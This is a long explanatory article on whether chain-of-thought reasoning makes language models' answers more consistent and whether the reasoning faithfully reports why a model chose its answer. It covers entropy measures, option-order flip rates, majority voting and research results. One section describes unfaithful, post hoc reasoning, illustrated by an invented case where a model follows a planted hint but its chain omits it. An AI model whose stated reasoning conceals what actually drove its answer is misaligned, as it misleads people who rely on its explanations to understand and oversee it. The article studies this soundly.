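# Chain-of-thought explanations: whether they stabilise a model's answers and whether they give its real reasons

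## What are chain-of-thought explanations, stable answers and faithful explanations?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. A model that can answer a question in one word can usually also write a page of steps first. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced the technique mainly to get better answers. People also read the steps as an explanation, since they have the form of one.

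A chain of thought can therefore make a model give the same answer each time somebody asks the same question. Separately, it may or may not state the reasons for that answer.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, describes this loop, which produces everything a model writes, including its reasoning.

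The pick is usually a random draw, called sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one for each token, with longer pieces for more likely tokens. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. At T = 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

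The same question can get different answers because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. Small differences can also grow, since each token depends on all the earlier ones. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at every step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, a single such token "derails" everything after it. That seems too strong for models that go back and correct their own steps, although they still compute every later token from a text that includes the implausible one.

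Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem mainly to server load. A server handles requests from many users in batches, whose size varies with traffic. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which can slightly change the totals and therefore the probabilities of the tokens. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is more likely.

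When a model answers a question x directly, it samples the answer y from p(y | x), the probability of y given x. With a chain of thought, the model first samples a chain r from p(r | x) and then samples the answer from p(y | x, r), so the chain can influence the answer. Sun contrasts this with predict-then-explain, in which the model gives its answer first and then writes an explanation from the question and the answer, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. But a chain of thought doesn't necessarily influence the answer either, because p(y | x, r) may be the same whichever chain the model writes.

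### Prompted chains, trained chains and what the user sees

The term "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The method changes only the prompt, adding a few worked examples (eight for most of the paper's arithmetic problems). In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The example shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving 11 as the answer. When the next question is about apples in a cafeteria, the model follows the pattern and writes its own steps. A shorter version replaces the examples with the words "Let's think step by step".

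Wei and colleagues chose the term "chain of thought" partly because the steps come before the answer, while explanations normally come after it. They still listed interpretability as an advantage of the method, saying that the chain offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". They claimed only that the chain suggests how the model might have reached its answer, and said that a full account of the computations behind the answer remained an open question.

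A reasoning model doesn't need such a prompt, because its training, usually by reinforcement learning, has taught it to write long chains by default. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a fairly pure case, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model produced 16 outputs for each question. The scoring rule gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the designated tags, but did not grade the content of the reasoning. During training, the chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly went back over its own steps.

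Those chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of reasoning in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. These changes make a chain easier to follow, but they have no obvious bearing on whether it is a true account, because none of the rewards that *DeepSeek-R1* lists compares the text with the computation that produced the answer.

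Commercial products separate the thinking text from the answer, and often the user never sees the chain itself. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* says the hidden reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers can request a summary but not the raw text. Anthropic's equivalent page, *Thinking*, says that a different model writes the summary, that many recent models omit the summary by default, and that no setting returns the raw chain. The "thinking" shown in such a product is one model's account of another model's text, and it could misstate the chain even if the chain were a perfect record of the computation. With models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek-R1, researchers can read the chain directly.

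### What makes an answer stable

A model's answer distribution is the probability of each possible final answer to a question. We can estimate it by asking the model the same question a thousand times and calculating the share of responses that give each final answer. The chains of thought may differ in nearly every word and still reach the same answer, so variety in the text is a poor guide to variety in the answers.

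Researchers also have to decide which answers count as the same. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Lettered options avoid this problem. If the model answers directly, researchers can also read the probability of each letter from the model without sampling. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the exact calculation would have to add up the contributions of every chain it could have written, so in practice researchers sample a number of chains and count the answers.

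Answer entropy turns the distribution into one number, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. If a model always picks B on a question with four options, the only term is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. If it picks each option a quarter of the time, each of the four terms is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the entropy is 2 bits, the most that four options allow. A model that gives one option 70% and the other three 10% each has an entropy of about 1.36 bits. Part of the entropy comes from differences between chains, and part remains after the model has written a particular chain.

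The entropy is the same whichever option has the 70%. A model that is firmly right can have the same entropy as one that is firmly wrong, so entropy measures only how settled an answer is.

Entropy can also look lower than it is. An answer with a true probability of 90% will appear in all of ten runs about 35% of the time, giving an estimated entropy of 0. Greedy decoding can be even more misleading. If the model answers with a letter straight away and the four letters have probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, greedy decoding returns the first letter practically every time, though it is only slightly more likely than the others.

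"Stable" has more than one meaning in this literature, and entropy captures only stability under repeated sampling: same prompt, same settings, same answer. Stability under rewording or reordering is a different property. Here the researcher paraphrases the question or shuffles the options and checks whether the chosen answer survives. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the choice changes when only the order of the options does. A model with a strong pull towards whatever stands first could have an entropy of 0 on every prompt and still flip constantly. (The reverse confusion is possible too. If a model's answers are close to coin tosses, many will change after a shuffle that had no effect on them, and a fair test has to allow for that.)

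A model's answers to logically linked questions can also contradict each other. Suppose a model always answers yes when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and also always answers yes when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. To find the contradiction, someone has to compare the two answers, because repeating either question won't reveal it and rewording either one may not.

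### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language technology in general in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, before chains of thought were common, and warned that researchers often confused the two. Whether the answer is correct is a separate question.

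An invented example helps to distinguish them. A prompt asks which metal melts at the lowest temperature: (A) aluminium, (B) lead, (C) tin or (D) zinc. It also contains the line "A professor of metallurgy thinks the answer is C." The model picks lead in nine runs out of ten without that line, but tin in nine out of ten when the line is included. In the runs where it picks tin after seeing the line, its chain of thought lists the melting points (aluminium 660 °C, zinc 420 °C, lead 327 °C and tin 232 °C) and concludes that the answer is C.

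The answer and figures are correct, and the argument is sound. But the professor's line is what moved the model from lead to tin, and the chain never mentions it, so the explanation is unfaithful as an account of why the model chose tin. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on explanations in tasks that combine images and text, quotes a definition in which the researcher Camburu warns against confusing a sound argument with a faithful explanation, because a good argument for solving the task can exist independently of how the model made its decision.

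Suppose the professor now recommends zinc (option D). If the model follows the recommendation and writes "the professor favours D and I have nothing better to go on", its explanation is probably faithful, even though the reasoning is weak and the answer is wrong.

In the tin case, the model may have settled on C as soon as it processed the professor's line, then produced the melting points as support. This would be post hoc reasoning, which is text written to support an answer the model has already settled on. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it similarly in *FaithCoT-Bench*, as steps that rationalise a predetermined answer. The reasoning is "post hoc" because it comes after the model settles on an answer, even though it appears before the answer in the text. Alternatively, the professor's line may have led the model to recall the figure for tin, and comparing the figures then decided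 the answer. In that case, the chain would report the comparison but leave out the professor's influence. The text would be the same either way, and researchers disagree about whether the omission in the second case is enough to call the chain unfaithful.

Finding a chain sensible therefore doesn't establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject checking explanations against correct answers, because a mistaken answer can have a faithful explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better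 decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simplifies, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task rather than whether it passes or fails.

### Why a firm answer makes the explanation more convincing

Alona Fyshe observes in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article for the Canadian AI institute Amii, that when a person thinks aloud, listeners can usually assume the words match the thoughts. Fyshe cautions that this assumption does not carry over to language models. It is hard to drop, however, because a firm answer with reasons attached seems to have been given for those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation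 for the program's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

Stability and faithfulness can each occur without the other. A model might write a different chain on each run and actually follow each one to a different answer, which would make the explanations faithful but the answers unstable. In the tin case, the answer is stable but the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a suspicious reader gives the model the same prompt, including the professor's line, ten more times, and nine of the runs return tin with the melting points set out neatly. The reader has learned that the answer was not a fluke of one run, and will probably trust the explanation more too. But because the professor's line was in all ten prompts, the repetition could not have revealed its effect. The reader would have to delete the line and run the prompt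 several more times to see that.

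## Why would writing out reasoning settle a model's answer?

When a chain of thought ends with "so the answer is B", the model almost always answers B. But the next run on the same question may produce a chain that supports C, so writing out the reasoning can fix the answer within each run without making it the same across runs. A short calculation separates these two kinds of uncertainty.

### Splitting the answer entropy in two

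Let Q be the question, C the chain and A the final answer. Answer entropy is the average of −log₂ p(a|Q) over many runs. For a single run with chain c and answer a,

−log₂ p(a|Q) = −log₂ p(a|Q,c) + log₂ [p(a|Q,c) / p(a|Q)]

This holds for any numbers, since the two p(a|Q,c) terms cancel. Averaging both sides over all runs gives

H(A|Q) = H(A|Q,C) + I(A;C|Q)

The left side is the total answer entropy. H(A|Q,C) is the answer entropy given one chain, averaged over the chains the model might write. I(A;C|Q), the mutual information, measures how much better someone could predict the answer after seeing the chain. It is never negative, so seeing the chain can't increase uncertainty on average. A particular chain still can, for instance by concluding that two answers are equally good.

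Suppose a model's chains argue for A in 80% of samples, for B in 15% and for C in 5%. The answer matches the chain's conclusion with probability 0.98, and each of the other two options has probability 0.01. Whichever chain the model writes, the entropy left is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 2 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.16 bits

Across all chains, A appears with probability 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.786, and the same calculation gives 0.1555 for B and 0.0585 for C. The total entropy of the answer is therefore about 0.93 bits. About 0.16 bits of that remain once the chain is fixed, and the other 0.77 bits or so depend on which chain the model sampled.

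Most of the uncertainty here comes from disagreement between chains. If the answer matched the chain every time, total uncertainty would fall only from 0.93 to 0.88 bits. If 95% of chains supported A, 3% B and 2% C, it would fall to 0.43 bits, even if 2% of answers still didn't match their chains. Someone who reads a single run sees an answer that follows from its chain, but can't tell that one chain in five supports a different answer.

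Mutual information is also symmetric. It measures how closely the chain and the answer are related, and is the same whether the model worked out the answer in the chain or only stated it there.

### Reasoning compared with answering directly

Suppose the same model picks A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% when it has to give a letter straight away. The entropy of those answers is about 1.49 bits, so reasoning has lowered the total entropy to 0.93 bits.

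Writing out reasoning is not mathematically guaranteed to make a model's answers more consistent. H(A|Q) in the equation above describes runs in which the model reasons first, and direct answers come from a different distribution. If the direct answers had split 90/5/5, their entropy would have been 0.57 bits, and the same chains would have raised it to 0.93. This might happen when a question has one obvious but doubtful answer, because reasoning brings up alternatives that a quick reply would have skipped.

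This distinction is easy to lose in practice. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) uses the same split to define a chain's usefulness, I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z), where X is the question, Z is the chain and Y is the answer. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Qwen3-8B then supplied the probabilities for each token of the answer, first with no reasoning steps and then with one more step at a time. The paper therefore measures the drop in entropy from direct answering, which can be negative, although mutual information cannot. In some subjects, the average entropy did rise along the chains that ended in wrong answers.

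Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, compared chain-of-thought with direct answering more explicitly. They gave six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, prompts containing four worked examples with or without reasoning steps. They measured token entropy on three datasets with a fixed set of answers: AQuA (algebra questions with five options), Sports and Coin Flip (both yes or no). Entropy was substantially lower with the chain-of-thought prompts, and it was also lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

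However, they used greedy decoding, which produces one chain per question, so their measurement is closer to the entropy given one chain than to the total entropy. In the worked example, it would compare 1.49 bits with 0.16 and miss the 0.77 bits from the choice of chain. The result is good evidence that a model's next-word predictions become more certain after it writes out steps, but weaker evidence that it would give the same answer on another run.

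Sampling several chains avoids this problem. In *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used semantic entropy, which groups answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. They had GPT-3.5-turbo reason about AQuA questions for three rounds, including the earlier reasoning in the prompt for the next round. Semantic entropy generally fell, but for some questions it rose throughout, changed direction or stayed the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that errors in the earlier reasoning can mislead the model in later rounds.

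Some of this variation is probably chance. The main experiments sampled three chains per question, and three answers can produce only three entropies: 0 bits if all agree, 0.92 if two agree and 1.58 if all differ. Even if the true answer distribution for a question never changed, its measured entropy could still jump between these values from round to round. The comparison is also between one round of reasoning and the next, so it doesn't show how reasoning compares with answering directly.

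### What a chain adds to the question

A model can be uncertain of the answer to a mathematics problem, even though the problem determines it, because the computation the model does for one token may not be enough to reach the answer reliably. Writing out steps can reduce this uncertainty by giving the model more computation and letting it use the result of each step in the next. Once "27 × 14 = 378" is in the text, the model can copy 378 instead of working it out while also doing something else.

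Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, looked for this contribution by measuring how much the question helps to predict the chain:

IG(C,Q) = H(C) − H(C|Q)

The higher the value, the more the chain draws on the question rather than adding something new. Across nine datasets and four open models, the value was lowest for mathematics, where chain of thought improved accuracy most, and highest for commonsense questions, where it improved accuracy least. Li and colleagues conclude that chain of thought helps more when it adds information that the question doesn't contain.

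That fits the idea of a chain as a record of intermediate results, but the measure doesn't distinguish useful results from padding. A chain full of irrelevant remarks would also be hard to predict from the question. The datasets also differ in difficulty, which could account for part of the pattern, since Li and colleagues themselves found that chain of thought helps more on questions the model usually gets wrong without it.

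Yang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the chain narrows the model's options by giving it a template to follow: state the quantities, combine them, then write "the answer is". They counted how often the output followed this template on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using prompts written for that dataset and prompts borrowed from others. Across prompts, the correlation between this count and accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the model. This doesn't show that the template was responsible, because a prompt with arithmetic examples could improve both the format and the arithmetic. The two explanations are also compatible, since a template that makes the model write down intermediate quantities gives it something to calculate with.

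### Where along the chain the answer settles

If intermediate results do the work, the answer should become more certain as they accumulate. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by repeatedly interrupting the model. At each step they added a phrase such as "The answer is", followed by the opening of an answer box, which forced the model to answer with whatever reasoning it had written so far. They then computed the entropy at each token of the forced answer and took the average:

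Hᵢ = −(1/m) Σⱼ Σᵤ Pⱼ(u) log Pⱼ(u)

Here i is the step, m is the number of tokens in the forced answer, and Pⱼ(u) is the probability of vocabulary item u at position j. The formula averages over the answer's tokens, so the result isn't quite the entropy of the whole answer. If a three-token answer has one bit of uncertainty in its first token and none in the others, the average is a third of a bit.

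They applied the method to 100 problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, using three open reasoning models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Entropy stayed high for a while, dropped abruptly and then remained low. The drop came 30–34% of the way through the chain on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones. The strongest of the three models settled earliest. In the 4-billion-parameter model, forced answers were right less than 20% of the time before the drop and more than 60% afterwards. Accuracy kept rising for about 20 steps after the drop, and the models often wrote another 30% or more of the chain after the correct answer had appeared.

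That drop looks sharp partly because of how Xu and colleagues averaged the chains. Chains differ in length, so they lined them up at the point where each one's entropy fell most steeply. Any set of jagged curves lined up this way will show a fall at the centre. Pure noise wouldn't stay low afterwards, though, and the six individual chains plotted show the same high and low plateaus. Guo instead stretched or shrank the chains to a common length and found that entropy fell gradually over the course of correct solutions. The two results would be compatible if each chain drops suddenly but at a different point, because the average would then slope gently.

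Individual chains also settle less steadily than the average does. Xu and colleagues classified the chains that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote for problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. They found that 36% moved into the low-entropy state and stayed there, 63% returned to higher entropy at least once, and 1% never settled. Some chains settled on wrong answers.

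### Letting an interrupted chain continue

Forcing a model to answer before it finishes reasoning shows what it would say if it had to stop there. The model may be quite unsure at that point and still reach the same final answer every time it finishes. For example, a forced answer before a long multiplication could be little better than a guess, even if the model always gets the multiplication right when it works through it.

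Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured where the model would end up. They cut a chain at some point, let the model continue from there 128 times with fresh random draws, and counted the final answers. This gives two quantities:

- Potential is the probability that a continuation reaches the correct answer.
- Stability is the probability that a continuation reaches the answer that the original chain gave, right or wrong.

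The two are the same for a chain that ended correctly. "Stability" here means how consistent the answers are across repeated runs from one partial chain, rather than from the question alone.

With continuations, unlike forced answers, the entropy of the final answer must fall or stay level on average as the chain gets longer, because all the runs come from one distribution and each new piece of chain adds information for predicting the answer. Bachmann and colleagues prove a related result for potential: among chains that end correctly, its average never decreases from one token to the next. They take this to reflect a gradual accumulation of evidence. But the proof would also apply to a model that picked its answer by tossing coins, because it covers only the chains that end correctly. Over all chains, right and wrong, the average potential doesn't change. If a model solves a problem 30%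 of the time, the average potential is 30% at the start and still 30% at the end, when it is 100% for 30% of the chains and 0% for the rest.

Single chains were far more erratic than the average. Bachmann and colleagues took correct chains for AIME 2024 problems that a model solved only some of the time and measured each chain's potential at 20 points. They called a chain monotone if its potential never fell by more than 10 percentage points between consecutive measurements.

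| Model | Monotone chains | Chains with a fall of at least 30 points | Chains with potential under 5% just before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning model) | 15% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Sampling error probably explains part of the low share of monotone chains. With 128 continuations per measurement, a chain whose true potential stayed at 50% would show a fall of more than 10 percentage points between neighbouring measurements about one time in twenty. Over 20 measurements, more than half of such chains would fail the monotonicity test by chance. Chance falls are much less common when the potential is close to 0 or 1, and chance can't explain falls of 30 percentage points or more. On HumanEval, a set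 of programming problems, the curves were smoother, with 42–73% of chains monotone in the three models tested.

Many of the large falls came from approaches that looked reasonable but did not lead to a solution. In one chain about the dimensions of a box, the model applied a valid standard inequality, but the bound was too weak and the potential dropped sharply. The potential recovered once the chain stated that two of the dimensions had to be equal. Between 36% and 62% of chains, depending on the model, contained at least one jump of 40 points or more between neighbouring measurements. This suggests that a few steps often determine whether the model succeeds.

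Those steps aren't always the ones a person would find hard. One AIME problem gives the time a walker takes at two speeds, including a coffee stop, and asks how long the walk would take at a third speed. The potential changed little while the model set up the equations and solved for the speed. Most of the rise came afterwards, when the model only had to find the length of the stop and add two numbers.

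Some correct answers had almost no connection with the reasoning before them. The last column of the table covers cases where the potential was below 5% just before the end, but the model still gave the right answer. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all of these to guessing. In one, a Qwen3-0.6B chain made no progress for almost its entire length, then ended with the correct answer, 80, and a statement that the reasoning didn't support it.

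They also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's chain. As little as 20% of the chain let the weaker models solve problems they had previously failed, even when it came from a different model family. This is more direct evidence that the text itself can change the answer, because the researchers changed only the text. But it doesn't show whether the weaker models were helped by a good first step or were simply given the answer, which a strong model might well reach in the first fifth of a long chain.

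The stability curves show how early an answer can become fixed. Bachmann and colleagues expected correct answers to be more stable than wrong ones, but the two often had similar curves, and some wrong answers were already very likely early in the chain. If nine out of ten continuations from the first tenth of a chain reach the same wrong answer, that answer is mostly settled before the rest of the chain is written. It is unclear how common this is, because the plotted curves cover only one AIME problem for each of two small models.

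## Do models answer more consistently when they reason first?

Reasoning first makes some models' answers more consistent, makes little difference to others, and occasionally makes answers less consistent. An answer usually settles within a single chain of thought, so the test of consistency is whether it stays the same on another run or when the options are reordered.

### Changing the order of the options

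Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give a simple example of an answer that depends on the order of the options. They asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model answered A. They then rotated the options so that a different one came first each time. The model still answered A every time, so its answer changed from heat to electrical, solar and light. This counts as a flip because the flip rate compares the content of the chosen options, not their letters.

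Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured flip rates with two prompts. One asked for only a letter, and the other asked the model to reason briefly step by step before answering. They used 1,140 questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and all 1,172 test questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each model answered every question once per rotation, usually four times, and a question counted as flipped unless the model chose the same content every time. The temperature was 0 throughout.

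| Model | Test | Flip rate, letter only | Flip rate, reasoning first | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | MMLU | 20.3% | 13.1% | −7.2 (−9.7 to −4.7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MMLU | 22.5% | 21.3% | −1.1 (−4.1 to 1.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 31.2% | 33.8% | +2.5 (−0.2 to 5.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 54.7% | 53.3% | −1.5 (−4.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | ARC-Challenge | 6.1% | 3.8% | −2.3 (−3.8 to −0.9) |
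| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ARC-Challenge | 8.4% | 11.0% | +2.7 (0.8 to 4.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 14.2% | 14.9% | +0.7 (−1.5 to 2.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 30.0% | 31.2% | +1.3 (−1.6 to 4.3) |

Reasoning clearly lowered the flip rate for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on both tests. It raised the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 on ARC-Challenge. In the other five comparisons, the interval for the change in flip rate includes zero. The models wrote short chains in response to a prompt, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the results may not carry over to the long chains of reasoning models.

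Reasoning can change how a model's answers flip without changing how often they do. Hanna and Feng also measured how much accuracy depended on the correct option's position. For Llama on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.6 points to 0.8 with reasoning. Ok and colleagues prove that, when every option appears equally often in every position, this standard deviation equals the flip rate multiplied by the standard deviation among the flipping questions alone. Dividing by Llama's flip rates therefore gives a standard deviation among the flipping questions of about 10 points without reasoning and 1.5 with it. With reasoning, Llama still changed its answer on about half the questions, but its changes hardly favoured any position. For Qwen on MMLU, however, the standard deviation across all questions rose from 2.3 points to 3.6 with reasoning.

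### Repeating the same prompt

Some flips have nothing to do with order, because a model can change its answer even when it gets the same prompt again. Hanna and Feng checked this on 100 questions from each test, running each prompt four times at temperature 0. Answers changed more often with reasoning than without it in all eight comparisons.

If order had no effect, rotating the options four times would change about as many answers as repeating the prompt four times. Subtracting the rate of changes from repetition from the flip rate therefore gives a rough estimate of how many extra questions flip because of order. The last two columns of the table show the result.

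| Model | Test | Changed on repeat, letter only | Changed on repeat, reasoning first | Extra flips, letter only | Extra flips, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | MMLU | 0% | 4% | 20 points | 9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MMLU | 3% | 12% | 20 points | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 1% | 21% | 30 points | 13 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 10% | 27% | 45 points | 26 points |
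| GPT-4.1 mini | ARC-Challenge | 0% | 2% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ARC-Challenge | 0% | 5% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0% | 8% | 14 points | 7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 1% | 7% | 29 points | 24 points |

By this estimate, reasoning reduced the effect of order everywhere and roughly halved it on MMLU. Run-to-run variation could also account for Claude's higher flip rate on ARC-Challenge. The estimate is rough because the repeats cover only 100 questions per test. The small sample could explain some of the differences on ARC-Challenge, but the differences on MMLU are too large for that.

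Answers probably vary more with reasoning because the text is longer. At temperature 0, answers vary because of rounding differences, which can change a one-letter answer only if two letters are almost tied. A chain of thought contains many more tokens, and therefore many more near-ties.

These results make it hard to tell whether reasoning reduced the models' uncertainty or only changed how it showed up. Suppose a model gives one option 51% and another 49%. If it has to reply with just a letter at temperature 0, it picks the 51% option on practically every run. Reordering the options can reverse that small preference, and the model then picks the other option just as regularly. If it reasons first, an early difference in wording may lead it to either option on any run. The model is equally unsure in both cases, but the uncertainty looks like an effect of order when it replies with just a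 letter and like run-to-run variation when it reasons. Llama's results fit this pattern, since its flip rate barely moved while its changes stopped depending on position. A fairer comparison would sample answers with and without reasoning many times, in every order and at the same temperature above 0.

Run-to-run variation also matters for newer models that reply with a single letter. Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions and compared how often two replies differed with the answer options in the same order and in different orders. GPT-6.1 Sol's replies differed on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed. GPT-5.6 Terra's differed on 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer detectably more often when the options were reordered, on 21.0% of questions compared with 16.8%.

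### A medical model that did worse with reasoning

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Asking the model to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%. The model also chose option A more often, for 52.3% of the questions instead of 45.9%, although A was correct for only 32.2%.

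Part of this shift may come from how they extracted the answers. Their program took the first valid letter in the output, which they limited to 256 tokens. In one example they print, the chain discusses the options in turn, starting with "A) Tuberculosis", and apparently hits the limit before reaching a conclusion. They count the answer as A. If this happened often, some of the model's apparent preference for A would only reflect its habit of discussing A first. The size of the shift is also uncertain. Their summary score for position bias rises from 0.137 without reasoning to 0.275 with it, but applying their formula to the letter shares they report gives a rise from about 0.07 to 0.10.

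The paper also reports that shuffling the options changed the model's answer 59.1% of the time. This figure appears to come from letter-only prompts, so it doesn't show whether reasoning made the model more or less sensitive to order. The paper's results on option order are also hard to reconcile. Moving every option along by one place supposedly cut accuracy from 47.6% to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing. Yet when Sadanandan and Behzadan ran 1,000 questions in four orders, average accuracy was 45.1%. If order mattered that much, the average should have fallen much further.

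### Asking for a reason along with a number

Answers can also vary when there are no options to reorder. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", into probabilities from 0 to 100. One prompt asked for only a number, and another asked for a number and a reason of three or four sentences. They sent each prompt ten times per expression at the provider's default temperature, so the answers could vary between repeats.

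Most models gave more consistent numbers when the prompt also asked for a reason. One exception was GPT-5.4 nano, whose answers for "impossible" varied much more with this longer prompt, even though the word has an obvious value of 0.

The visible explanation can't have made the number steadier, because the prompt listed the number before the reason. Something else must have, such as the longer instructions, which also told the model to keep the reason consistent with the number. Some of the models can also reason in hidden text before they write anything visible, though they could do that with either prompt.

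Asking for a reason made each model's numbers more consistent, but it also increased the differences between models. If one model always gives 15 for "unlikely" and another always gives 30, both are perfectly stable, and someone who uses only one of them can't notice the disagreement.

### Giving several models the same chain

Models agree with each other more when they read the same reasoning. Pal and colleagues (2026) found that a shared chain of thought raised agreement between models on medical calculations from 25% to 66%, though some of that agreement was on wrong answers.

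That result differs from the one for probability words because of where the text comes from. A model that writes its own explanation can follow its own habits, whereas models that continue from one shared chain start with the same intermediate results and the same mistakes. If the chain uses the wrong formula for kidney function, every model that relies on it will tend to arrive at the same wrong dose. Their agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm the answer or show that the chain faithfully describes why the original model chose it.

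### Majority voting over chains

A single model can also give more consistent answers if the user samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called self-consistency.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain independently leads to A with probability p. For an odd number of chains n, the probability that A wins the vote is

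P(A wins) = Σ (n choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k, the number of chains that lead to A, runs from (n + 1)/2 to n. If p = 0.7, a single chain gives A 70% of the time, but a vote over 15 chains gives A about 95% of the time. The answer entropy falls from 0.88 bits to 0.29. Two single runs would agree 58% of the time, and two separate votes would agree about 90% of the time. Differences between chains caused much of the entropy in the earlier worked example, and voting averages over those differences.

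Voting can only strengthen a preference the model already has. If each chain chooses between two answers and picks A with probability 0.5, both answers are equally likely to win. At 0.51, a vote over 15 chains picks A only about 53% of the time. A wrong answer with a 70% chance of appearing in each chain wins the same vote about 95% of the time.

Hanna and Feng tried a version of this in which each of the four votes came from a different order of the options, which cancels some of the effect of any one order. On MMLU, voting raised Llama's accuracy by 2.8 points when the model gave only letters and by 5.1 points when it reasoned first. Voting helped more with reasoning than without it in seven of the eight comparisons, all except GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU. One would expect this if reasoning makes a model's errors more scattered, because voting removes errors that vary between runs and keeps the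 ones that most runs share.

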